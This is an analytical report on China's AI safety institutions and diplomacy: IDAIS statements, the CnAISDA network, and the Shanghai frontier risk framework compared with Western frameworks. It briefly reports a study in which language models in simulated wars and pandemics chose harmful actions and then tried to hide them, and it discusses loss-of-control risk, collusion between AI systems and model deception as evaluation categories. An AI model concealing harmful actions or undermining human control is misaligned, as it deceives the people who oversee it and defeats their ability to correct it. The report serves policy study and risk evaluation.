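The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, shows more clearly how a concept can change. The scientists wrote that the world should "recognize AI safety as a global public good". In economics, a public good is one that everyone can enjoy at once and nobody can easily be kept from enjoying, such as clean air. Protection from an AI catastrophe fits this definition well. Each country benefits even if others provide it, so each is tempted to do too little. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* therefore proposed an international body that would check safety measures, with penalties such as loss of access to markets.

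In the Chinese version of the statement, "AI safety" was translated as 人工智能安全 (AI anquan). Anquan is broader than "safety", so a Chinese reader could take the sentence as support for a wider range of controls than the English suggests.

Premier Li used a similar phrase at WAIC in July 2025. According to Concordia AI, he stressed that AI should be "an international public good" and reaffirmed China's support for building AI capacity in developing countries. His phrase omits the word anquan, so the public good is AI itself. Countries with advanced AI would then owe everyone access, rather than the restraint and openness to inspection they would owe if safety were the public good, and a country that restricts exports of chips or models would be at fault.

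Li also addressed safety, saying in the same speech that people should always control AI. There is no proof that Li's phrase came from the scientists, since diplomats often talk about public goods. But the comparison shows why a shared term is weak evidence of a shared policy. The Venice signatories wanted limits on dangerous AI and Li wanted wider access to useful AI, but a foreign reader who found "public good" in both texts might think they agreed.

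### Security talks and international reports

The unofficial talks on military AI that Fu Ying and John Allen described began before IDAIS. They were between Tsinghua's CISS and the Brookings Institution, which Allen then headed. Such meetings are called Track 2 when everyone attends in a private capacity, and Track 1.5 when some officials take part. Concordia AI found eight such dialogues between China and the West from 2022 to early 2024 that focused on AI, of which only two dealt mainly with frontier safety. Most participants were experts in foreign policy or defence, and few were scientists or people from industry. Fu connects these dialogues with IDAIS, as the head of CISS and a signatory of three IDAIS statements.

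Chinese experts also take part in writing international reports. The largest is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley to survey the scientific evidence. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists China among the governments and organisations that nominated experts to advise on the text. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were senior advisers. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was the only member of the writing group from an organisation based in China. None of the 18 companies that reviewed the draft was Chinese, although Chinese companies make several of the world's best open-weight models.

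Ng had also helped to write the interim edition of 2024. At Seoul, Tse asked for its section on dangerous science to cover chemistry as well as biology, and the 2026 edition has a section on both. Tse's request may have influenced this change, but other contributors may have wanted it too. Chinese institutions also carry the report's findings back to China. The new edition appeared in February 2026, and later that month Liu and Yuan (2026) summarised it for a governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*.

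Chinese participation was much broader in Singapore. In May 2026 the Singapore government brought researchers together to agree on what safety research the world most needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists 14 steering committee members, five of them from organisations based in China: Tse, Xue, Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zhou Bowen. Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI was the third lead writer, and two of its staff worked in the secretariat. Contributors included two from CAICT and others from Alibaba, Ant Group, Huawei and ByteDance.

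These companies did not help review the Bengio report, whose secretariat is partly in the British government's AI Security Institute. Singapore may be an easier place for them to take part. Research priorities were also an easier subject, because they don't require a company to change a product. The contributors still agreed on matters that directly concern Chinese developers, such as testing an open-weight model before release to see whether someone could retrain it to cause harm.

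### Objections

Critics can object that the same few people keep agreeing with each other, and the membership lists support this. At least eight of the 14 people on the Singapore steering committee had signed an IDAIS statement, and Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Bengio and Russell appear in almost every project described here. Some of the analysts who describe this circle also belong to it. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie spoke at Concordia AI's 2024 forum, and Carnegie helped Concordia AI and CISS host a workshop on AI crises in 2025. Scott Singer, another Carnegie scholar, was in the same writing group as Ng. Agreement among these sources about China is therefore not fully independent evidence.

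But similar warnings have come from outside the circle. Zheng Nanning, a senior scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, first spoke publicly about frontier safety at that year's WAIC, warning that AI systems in charge of their own training might develop beyond human prediction and control. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned at the same conference that people could use AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A small circle can also have influence through the posts its members hold. Zhou Bowen took part in the Shanghai dialogue in 2025 and now chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou asked the group at its first meeting in March 2026 to anticipate frontier risks and to explore mutual recognition of test results with other countries.

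The second worry is that a bridging organisation has reason to exaggerate Chinese concern. Concordia AI is more useful to foreigners if China cares about frontier risk, and its founder, Tse, argues publicly that China does, including in a *Time* op-ed headlined "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." Yet Concordia AI often publishes findings that weaken this case. In 2024 it wrote that China's top leaders showed no apparent focus on frontier safety, and that companies' internal ethics practices were largely a "black box". Its *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term.

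Outside accounts are less enthusiastic but do not contradict these findings. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) concludes that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that made safety commitments at Seoul had fulfilled them. Any distortion in Concordia AI's reporting comes from selection, because it looks for frontier safety and leaves most of the censorship and state security to others. China Media Project warns that the search for common ground must not hide the party's political goals for AI, or how the party's idea of safety would be unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

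Caveats also tend to disappear when others repeat the findings. After talking to Tse, the host of The Cognitive Revolution told listeners that China did not sound like a country racing recklessly towards superintelligence, but admitted never having been there. MIRI presents its collection of Chinese statements as evidence that China wants to coordinate, although a speech is better evidence of what a government wants others to hear than of what its regulators will require.

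Finally, nobody in these exchanges can commit a government or a company, as the participants admit. The Singapore contributors wrote as individuals, and Bengio and colleagues state that their report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. At the 2024 forum, Sheehan argued for working within this limit through "safety in parallel", in which experts in each country would compare good practice and improve safety at home without waiting for their leaders to sign an agreement. Xue Lan also saw value in expert talks outside official channels, and acknowledged that Washington and Beijing may have expected different things from their official talks.

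Parallel work can spread a testing method, but the Beijing signatories asked for measures that only governments can take, such as registering training runs, admitting foreign auditors or closing a market. The United States and China began a new official dialogue on AI in 2026, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that AI was a major topic when Xi visited the White House that September.

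## How China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes was formed

When Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, China had no counterpart to deal with them. In February 2025, eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched CnAISDA in Paris to serve as that counterpart. It is a network of existing bodies, and its best-documented work so far has been meetings.

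### From Bletchley to Paris

In the Bletchley Declaration, China and the other signatories promised to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier safety. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that a group of governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to link their institutes. Chinese representatives attended the summit, but China did not join the agreement. The network had nine countries and the European Union as members when it first met, in San Francisco that November. China was not a member, though a few Chinese experts attended some sessions as individuals.

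Observers suggested that China may have been absent because its bureaucracy moved slowly or because the organisers wanted only like-minded partners. Chinese officials may also have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited. According to Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*, a newsletter account by an attendee, members of the Chinese delegation suspected that China had been excluded and saw the network as a Western effort to standardise model testing without it.

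Experts in China began to call openly for an institute in the summer of 2024. At BAAI's conference in June, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in reply to Max Tegmark, an American physicist who campaigns on AI risk. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* reports that Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang called for one in July. The same month, party leaders at the Third Plenum set the goal of an AI safety supervision system, and some observers expected an institute to follow.

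Several groups then appeared to compete for the role. Singer and colleagues describe new institutions in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi was especially active. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024 and later led the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which opened that September and serves the city much as a national institute serves a country. Also in September, he gave a speech at the United Nations with a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to a safety institute.

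CnAISDA's Chinese name translates to exactly the name on Zeng's slide, but neither Beijing-AISI nor a similarly named group that had opened in Shanghai in July is among its founders. If Beijing-AISI was a bid for the national role, it failed. Zeng still has a place in CnAISDA, whose website features him among its leaders, and his employer, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a founding member.

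By early 2025 Canada, France and India had also provided a different model, each dividing the work of a safety institute among several existing organisations. When France and India announced theirs in January, neither discussed whether people might struggle to control advanced AI. CnAISDA's founders chose a similar structure but kept the early British concern with catastrophic risk.

More than 60 experts took part in the launch on 11 February, according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Xue Lan, who chaired it, described CnAISDA as China's equivalent of a safety institute and said its purpose was to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative. Tegmark argued that powerful AI systems, like new drugs, should have to meet safety standards before use. Hu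 Guodong, from an industry ministry laboratory, described the benefits of AI in farming, business and medicine. The Tsinghua law professor Shen Weixing said that security should help innovation and not be an excuse for sacrificing development.

### Eight institutions without a head office

The founders are:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
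- BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- CAICT and CCID, the two think tanks under the industry ministry.

Singer and colleagues think this design let the government avoid choosing among rival institutions. Geopolitechs gives a less flattering explanation: Chinese research institutions lacked unified leadership on AI safety, and the government had not decided what it wanted. Both may be right, since a government that has not decided who should test AI models has good reason to avoid picking one institution.

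Tsinghua University is the centre of the network. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at the university, as are many of its leading figures. When it launched, its website was only in English and named ten experts but no director. CnAISDA had no known budget, staff or research team of its own, whereas the British institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

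Its official status was also unclear. The founders said they had government support, but no official confirmed this publicly until July 2025. Huo Fupeng, head of a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning ministry, then said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had suggested the NDRC as a possible sponsor. Huo's speech makes that more likely, but the NDRC's support would not give CnAISDA any power over AI developers.

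### Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng

CnAISDA's influence depends heavily on a few people who already had access to officials and foreign colleagues. Singer and colleagues profile four of them.

Andrew Yao gives the network scientific prestige. He won the Turing Award and founded Tsinghua's "Yao Class", an undergraduate programme whose graduates go on to leading Chinese AI start-ups and research institutions. Xi has sent him a public letter of praise. Yao is also unusually blunt about the dangers of AI. At WAIC in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In April 2026, he attended the fifth International Dialogue on AI Safety in London. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that the scientists at the meeting expected groups with little technical skill to gain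 some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year.

**Xue Lan**, the policy expert, is also dean of Schwarzman Scholars, a master's programme at Tsinghua in which about 80 per cent of students come from outside China. He led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a global public good. The paper appeared in July 2024, two months before the scientists in Venice adopted the same phrase, so the Venice statement did not introduce the idea to China.

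Fu Ying has been CnAISDA's main public spokesperson, although its website did not mention her at first. In the *South China Morning Post*, she presented the network as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. She admitted that scientific cooperation had poor prospects while geopolitical tension lasted, but asked the leading AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks anyway. She also defended open models against Bengio's warnings. By June 2026, her centre, CISS, had held 14 dialogues on AI and security with Brookings.

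Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI, links CnAISDA to the national committee on AI governance and to Beijing-AISI. His group at Beijing-AISI has developed ForesightSafety Bench, which covers AI agents, AI used in science, robots, and catastrophic and existential risks. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) treats this work as a major part of China's safety research, although Beijing-AISI is not one of CnAISDA's eight founders.

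### How its work compares with the British institute's

The British institute works with AI companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. CnAISDA does not appear to test models itself. Its founders CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI do, so they have some of the necessary skills, though Singer and colleagues found the quality of their tests sometimes unclear. CnAISDA has no known shared procedure for choosing a model, testing it and publishing the result.

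The British institute has its own researchers, whose work includes studying safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In China, CnAISDA's members do the research under their own names. For example, researchers at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute ran 14,400 simulated decisions with 12 language models in situations such as wars and pandemics. Many of the models chose harmful actions and then tried to hide them, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The paper came out a month after CnAISDA's launch in Paris, so the work must have begun before the launch and would probably have been done without CnAISDA.

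Early safety institutes also wanted to help set standards. CnAISDA has no formal place in China's standards system, where TC260 and a committee of the industry ministry draft the standards. But its founders CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory have people in senior positions on TC260's working group, so they can influence a national standard without CnAISDA's involvement.

CnAISDA's main purpose is international contact, which the British institute combines with testing and research. CnAISDA describes itself on its website as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with institutes abroad. With CnAISDA as a contact point, foreign officials no longer have to guess which Chinese laboratory or ministry to approach. It is less useful for technical work, because a foreign institute that wanted to test a model jointly would still need an agreement with one of CnAISDA's members. In March 2025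 the United States put one of those members, BAAI, on its Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers and also makes American organisations wary of other contact.

### What the name says in each language

The full Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, which translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The usual English version puts "safety" before "development", omits "research" and replaces "network" with "association". Safety may come first for the benefit of foreign readers. Singer and colleagues suggest that "association" may help avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

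The founders did not use the English name consistently, however. Tsinghua's report on the launch uses "Development and Safety Association" in the headline and "Safety and Development Association" near the end, while Fu wrote "Network" in her article. The English name was therefore probably not a carefully planned message to foreigners. The Chinese name is older and more stable, and DigiChina found it on an anonymous website archived in September 2024. Chinese policy routinely pairs development with security, so a Chinese institution in this field would probably have included both words in its name whatever its founders thought about catastrophic risk.

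### The six proposals

The founders presented an initiative on international cooperation at the launch. Singer and colleagues reprint it in English and Chinese, and the two versions differ in places.

| Subject | English version | Difference in the Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Global governance | The UN is the central forum and safety institutes share good practice; countries can curb "dangerous models" | Countries should "fully understand" the most advanced systems, where the English has "keeps abreast of" |
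| Misuse | Joint action against disinformation, manipulation of public opinion, terrorism and organised crime | Does not mention manipulation of public opinion |
| Severe risks | Scientific consensus on red lines, early-warning thresholds and more money for safety research | Asks for early warning but does not mention thresholds |
| Transparency | Governments, companies and researchers share information on standards, rules and technology | No important difference |
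| Technical safeguards | Research networks and expert panels to identify and assess risks | The experts' work includes testing |
| Help for poorer countries | Leading AI countries help others with infrastructure, testing platforms and governance | The aim is specifically better *safety* governance |

The proposal on severe risks is closest to the frontier safety agenda. In its English version, the founders wanted scientists and governments to agree on red lines and to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Bletchley Declaration had mentioned catastrophic harm. By adding existential risk, the founders committed state-backed Chinese institutions to a stronger term.

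The Chinese version asks only for early warning (预警) about such systems. The difference matters because setting a threshold requires agreeing in advance on the test result that triggers it, which giving a warning does not. This may just be loose translation, since the Chinese is more demanding than the English elsewhere, such as in its reference to testing. Still, a Chinese official who read only the Chinese text would not learn that the founders wanted thresholds.

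Neither version lists any red lines, although Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng had all endorsed the five agreed in Beijing eleven months earlier. They had endorsed those as individual scientists and experts, but apparently had to settle for a call for further consensus when speaking for eight institutions with government support.

The Chinese text of the proposal on global governance says that countries should be able to stop the distribution (分发) of dangerous models. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can copy it, so countries would have to identify the danger before release. The proposal does not say who would do that.

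### Activities since the launch

CnAISDA's first major public event after Paris was a three-hour plenary session on development and safety at WAIC in July 2025. According to Concordia AI, no main forum or plenary at WAIC had focused explicitly on safety before. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Xue and the heads of CAICT and CCID. CAICT and its industry alliance also released a revised set of voluntary company commitments at the session. CnAISDA's session publicized the commitments, but CAICT had started them before CnAISDA existed and continued to run them.

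In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers that CnAISDA's panels at that year's conference covered subjects much of the audience had probably never heard of, such as technical verification of AI agreements and systemic risks from AI agents. They also found that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese website.

On 18 July 2026, during WAIC, CnAISDA held a closed-door workshop on evaluation, standards and cooperation. Three of its four co-hosts were parts of Tsinghua University. More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India, Singapore, South Korea and the Netherlands, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance.

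The workshop was more technical than the Paris launch. Yao presented his team's work on safety benchmarks and automated testing. He grouped the risks of frontier AI into misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", and argued that shared standards and reproducible tests would build trust. Xue spoke about measuring national AI capability, and Xu Wei of Tsinghua spoke about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a Safety Capability Maturity Model.

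In Paris, CnAISDA's founders had described it mainly as a representative of China. The Tsinghua institute's account of the workshop also gave CnAISDA the tasks of advancing research on frontier safety evaluation and promoting standards. But seventeen months after CnAISDA's launch, workshop participants were still discussing what role AI safety research institutions should play.

As of early December 2026, CnAISDA does not appear to have announced a budget, a permanent staff, a legal mandate or a joint test with a foreign institute. Much of its work takes place in private, so it may have made arrangements that it has not announced. The eight founders were the same in July 2026 as at the launch.

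### Who gained from it

Singer and colleagues call CnAISDA "a significant victory" for a group of policy entrepreneurs, meaning experts who promote an idea and look for chances to get officials to adopt it. They think the government supported CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

The record since then largely supports their view of the government's motive. CnAISDA's known events bring Chinese experts together with foreigners, and it has no known duty to test Chinese models. But it has not become the only or the most important channel for such contacts. In September 2026, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that China and the United States would hold a dialogue on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The short announcement does not mention CnAISDA. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that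 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment. Assessing advanced models is the British institute's central work. CnAISDA's experts may be advising the Chinese side, but the two governments are dealing with each other directly.

It is harder to judge whether the experts have gained influence at home. In 2025 Singer and colleagues suggested that the group might already be influencing the thinking of China's leaders. Xi spoke about AI safety at WAIC in July 2026, and Paul Triolo writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that he heard a leading safety researcher joke that the remarks "could have been written by me". Xi's remarks are consistent with the suggestion but don't confirm it, because he has many other advisers. In the same collection, Alvin Wang Graylin reports that regulators still concentrate on information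 control and that AI companies mostly treat safety as compliance with rules. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks to be created quickly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chen evidently did not consider CnAISDA or any other existing body to be such a system.

China often divides responsibility for strategic technologies among overlapping bodies, so Triolo argues that foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. Triolo sees a useful division of labour in AI safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tools for testing models, while Tsinghua and Beijing-AISI work out which risks to test for and how to cooperate with other countries.

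This is a good argument about skills, but it does not settle who has authority over developers. Triolo finds little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand an unreleased model from a company such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its test results automatically affect a regulator's decision. The British institute was not set up as a regulator either, and relied on developers to cooperate. Shanghai AI Laboratory also develops large models itself, so a Chinese company that submitted a model for testing would be handing it to a competitor.

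## The Shanghai framework and its red and yellow lines

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is a procedure for deciding whether a powerful AI model is safe enough to develop and release. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025 as a voluntary guide for developers of general-purpose models. Concordia AI calls it China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from such models. A developer who follows it tests a model for dangerous abilities, compares the results with red and yellow lines, and then releases the model, restricts it or stops work on it.

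The laboratory applied the first version to 18 models in a technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated that report under the same title in February. Version 2.0 of the framework came out in July 2026. That November, Concordia AI and the Chinese company Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, added a companion for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the six steps and the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 but changes what a developer should do about them.

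### The six steps

| Step | What the developer starts with | What the developer has at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Published evidence, expert judgement and models of possible threats | A list of ways the model could cause severe harm |
| Set thresholds | The list of risks | Red and yellow lines for those risks |
| Analyse | The thresholds, and the model or the plan for it | Findings on whether the model has crossed a yellow line |
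| Evaluate | The findings and the strength of existing safeguards | A green, yellow or red zone, and a decision on release |
| Mitigate | The zone | New safeguards, and a fresh estimate of the remaining risk |
| Govern | The decisions made in the other five steps | People who answer for those decisions, and changes to the procedure as threats change |

In this procedure, testing belongs to risk analysis, and "risk evaluation" is the later decision about what to do with the results.

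AI45Lab's project page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, sorts the risks into four domains by source. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, and loss of control from a model's tendency to undermine human control. Accidents come from operators' mistakes or a model's misjudgements in critical infrastructure. Systemic risks arise when AI spreads faster than social and economic institutions can adapt to it. The laboratory's 2025 tests covered every domain except accidents.

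The developer sets thresholds by starting with the harm and working backwards. The red line is the harmful outcome, such as an attack that kills many people, and the yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to it. Staff may draw an event tree, which follows a first failure forward to its possible consequences, or a fault tree, which traces a harm back to its causes.

Analysis starts before training and continues after release, when the developer watches how people use the model and applies the findings to the next one. The developer may repeat the later steps, adding safeguards and estimating the risk again until it is acceptable. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever the developer makes an important change to the training data, the model's design, the tools it can use or how people access it.

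The governance step in version 2.0 deals mainly with the developer's internal risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability, so the developer decides which zone its own model belongs in.

### Environment, threat source and capability

The framework's method for setting thresholds is the E-T-C analysis, in which a developer considers three things together:

- **Deployment environment (E)** is the setting in which people use the model, including its users, the local rules, the systems connected to it and the available oversight.
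- **Threat source (T)** is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. It may be a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself.
- **Enabling capability (C)** is what the model can do without added safeguards. Analysts concentrate on bottleneck capabilities, the abilities that most directly determine whether the harm can happen.

A dangerous-capability test measures only C, but a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous when only a few vetted security firms can use it than when anyone can. The E-T-C analysis accounts for this difference, though it also makes the threshold harder to state as a test score.

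Tse and colleagues add a fourth factor, societal resilience (R), a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience improves, for example, when companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous requests. Tse and colleagues say a model crosses a threshold when E, T and C together "outpace what R can absorb". None of the four factors has a unit, so this comparison cannot be calculated. They recommend a "holistic judgment", which means two careful developers could reach different conclusions about the same model. A developer who publishes a model's weights also cannot choose which societies will have to absorb the harm.

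### Green, yellow and red zones

| Zone | Duty under the general framework | Duty under the open-weight companion |
|---|---|---|
| Green: manageable risk | Release the model normally and keep monitoring it | Publish the weights with documentation and follow the effects through available feedback |
| Yellow: the model has crossed an early-warning line | Strengthen the safeguards and control who uses the model and how | Release in stages, admit only approved users, or offer the model online while deciding whether to publish the weights |
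| Red: the model has crossed an intolerable threshold | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is low enough | Suspend or postpone release; if the weights are already public, work with others to limit the damage |

Developers have the most choice in the yellow zone. Under version 2.0, they can check customers' identities, filter requests and the model's answers, and supervise where and how customers use the model. Identity checks keep out some threat sources, and filters and supervision make the deployment environment safer, but none of these measures reduces what the model can do.

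A developer who publishes a model's weights loses all of these controls. Tse and colleagues therefore want open-weight models to count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones. They also want developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could make it do after further training, rather than by how it behaves on release.

The red-zone rule calls for suspending "development and/or deployment", so a developer could comply by keeping a model from the public while continuing to train it. This would protect against criminals who wanted to use the model, but not against a model that might escape its developers' control.

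### A cyberattack taken through the procedure

A hypothetical case shows how the steps fit together, though it does not use the framework's own specifications for cyber offence. A developer is about to release a model that writes excellent code. While identifying risks, its staff consider a criminal gang that wants to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. The gang has money but nobody who can find an unknown flaw in the hospital's software. The gang is the threat source, and the planned environment is a public website where anyone can open an account. The bottleneck capability is finding a flaw and writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it.

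The red line is an outcome in which unskilled criminals use the model to shut down hospitals or other essential services. The yellow line is a scenario in which the model writes a working exploit for realistic software without expert help, which could lead to that outcome.

For the analysis, the staff can use two kinds of test from the laboratory's 2025 report. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. In an autonomous attack test, it has to study a weakness and develop a working exploit on its own. If it manages this with realistic hospital software but cannot get through the layered defences of a whole hospital network, it has crossed the yellow line but not the red one.

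The developer puts the model in the yellow zone and cancels the public launch. It blocks requests for exploits and at first gives access only to vetted security firms, which can use the model to find and repair flaws. Staff then retest the model and try to get round the new controls. If the controls hold, a review board can approve wider access. If a later version can also defeat the hospital's defences, the developer moves it to the red zone and suspends the release.

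Deciding what counts as success is the hardest part. The model might write a working exploit in only two of a hundred attempts, or only for software that few hospitals use. The laboratory reported in July 2025 that none of its 18 models had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence, but that result depends on where it set that line.

### The AI-45° Law

The framework's guiding principle is Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law, under which safety should improve as fast as capability. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) draws the law on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. It argues that current development falls far below the 45-degree line because developers tend to build a model first and fix its weaknesses later. It places the red lines in the lower right, where capability is high and safety is low, and uses the yellow line to warn that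 a model is approaching that region.

The change in safety should equal the change in capability, or ΔS = ΔC. This can be measured only if safety and capability have comparable units, and the law's definition does not supply any. For example, a model that gains 10 points on a capability test and 5 on a safety test moves at an angle of about 27 degrees. If the testers mark the same safety test out of 200 instead of 100, the 5 points become 10 and the angle becomes 45 degrees, although the model is no safer.

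A model that starts below the line and then improves equally in both respects also stays the same distance below it. Yang and colleagues allow flexibility in following the law "within a defined range", but their definition of the law does not specify the range.

Zhou has since tried to define the safety side more precisely. At WAIC in 2025, he proposed five levels of general AI with matching safety standards. At the fourth level, a system would outperform 99 per cent of human experts in many fields and would need to be able to reflect on its own behaviour. Developers can use such a scale to see which safety methods should accompany which abilities, but they can't use it to show that safety and capability are improving at the same rate.

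Researchers can measure the direction of change more easily than the angle. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory measured general capability with 12 benchmarks and safety with separate tests. It found that newer models scored gradually lower on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion between AI systems. This is evidence that the gap between capability and safety is widening in those areas, and it doesn't depend on the 45-degree line.

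The law is more a slogan than a measurable rule, since no test could show that a developer had broken it. Yang and colleagues call it a "guiding principle". Even so, Huo Fupeng of the NDRC, the economic planning ministry, praised it at WAIC in 2025 as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety.

The graph also changes the meaning of a red line. Yang and colleagues took their red lines from the scientists' Beijing statement. That statement rules out certain behaviour, such as substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, however safe a system is otherwise. On the graph, a very capable system enters the red region only if its safety lags behind. The framework's own red lines are closer to the scientists' version, because they describe unacceptable outcomes rather than a gap between two scores.

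### Comparison with Western company frameworks

Western developers already had most of the framework's parts. The American testing organisation METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), such policies usually included red lines at which a developer had to pause and reassess. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) had also combined AI testing with risk management from other high-risk industries. It appeared five months before the Shanghai framework and has almost the same title.

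Yang and colleagues wrote that they meant their yellow line to complement and extend policies such as Anthropic's. The laboratory also ran some of its tests with Inspect, free software from the British AI safety institute.

Like the Shanghai framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two levels. An alert threshold gives early warning, and a critical capability level marks an ability that could lead to severe harm unless the company adds protections. Start Motion Media, a marketing company's site, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but no critical level in any of five areas, citing the safety summary Google DeepMind published in February 2026. Google DeepMind was continuing to add protections. A developer using the Shanghai framework would treat a yellow-zone model in much the same way. The upper levels differ more, since a critical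 capability level calls for protections while a red zone calls for a suspension.

Western companies also differ among themselves about what should follow a breach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some frameworks provide for deleting a model's weights and others only for pausing development. Companies also vary in how often they test and how large a safety margin they leave below a threshold.

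OpenAI defines severe harm more precisely. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company's 2026 framework covers foreseeable incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's staff still have to estimate whether a given test result makes such an incident likely. The Shanghai framework also has scales for severity and likelihood, according to AI45Lab.

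The Shanghai framework's attention to deployment environment (E) is more distinctive. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) focuses on the behaviour of individual models, which it sorts into three groups: how easily people can abuse a model, whether it has worrying tendencies such as deception, and whether its abilities have dangerous uses. These correspond roughly to threat source (T) and enabling capability (C). The Shanghai framework gives E equal standing with both.

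The risks covered also differ somewhat from those in Western frameworks, most of which focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. The Shanghai tests left out radiological and nuclear weapons but included persuasion as well as collusion between AI systems. The laboratory lists "societal stability" among the things frontier risks could threaten, alongside public health and national security. This wording suits the party's concern with public opinion, but the interest in persuasion was not unique to China. Several Western developers added harmful manipulation to their frameworks in 2025. None of the seven areas the laboratory tested covers violations of "core socialist values", the first concern in China's standard for generative AI services.

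Developers in both China and the West usually decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a line. But a Western company writes a framework for its own models, so outsiders can check its conduct against its published commitments. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote theirs for developers in general, so a company such as Alibaba or DeepSeek can ignore it without breaking a commitment.

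Some Western frameworks are now also linked to law. OpenAI maps its framework to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to California's law on frontier AI. The Chinese companion cites voluntary guidance from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee.

### Weaknesses and the authors' answers

Thresholds are hard to measure, in China as elsewhere. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a developer should state the probability and severity of the greatest risk it will accept, then pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable sign that the safeguards work. In the hospital case, the developer might track the share of exploit tasks that the model completes and the share of malicious requests that the filters block. It would also have to show why those two figures together imply an acceptably low risk of a serious attack, which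 a holistic judgement does not require.

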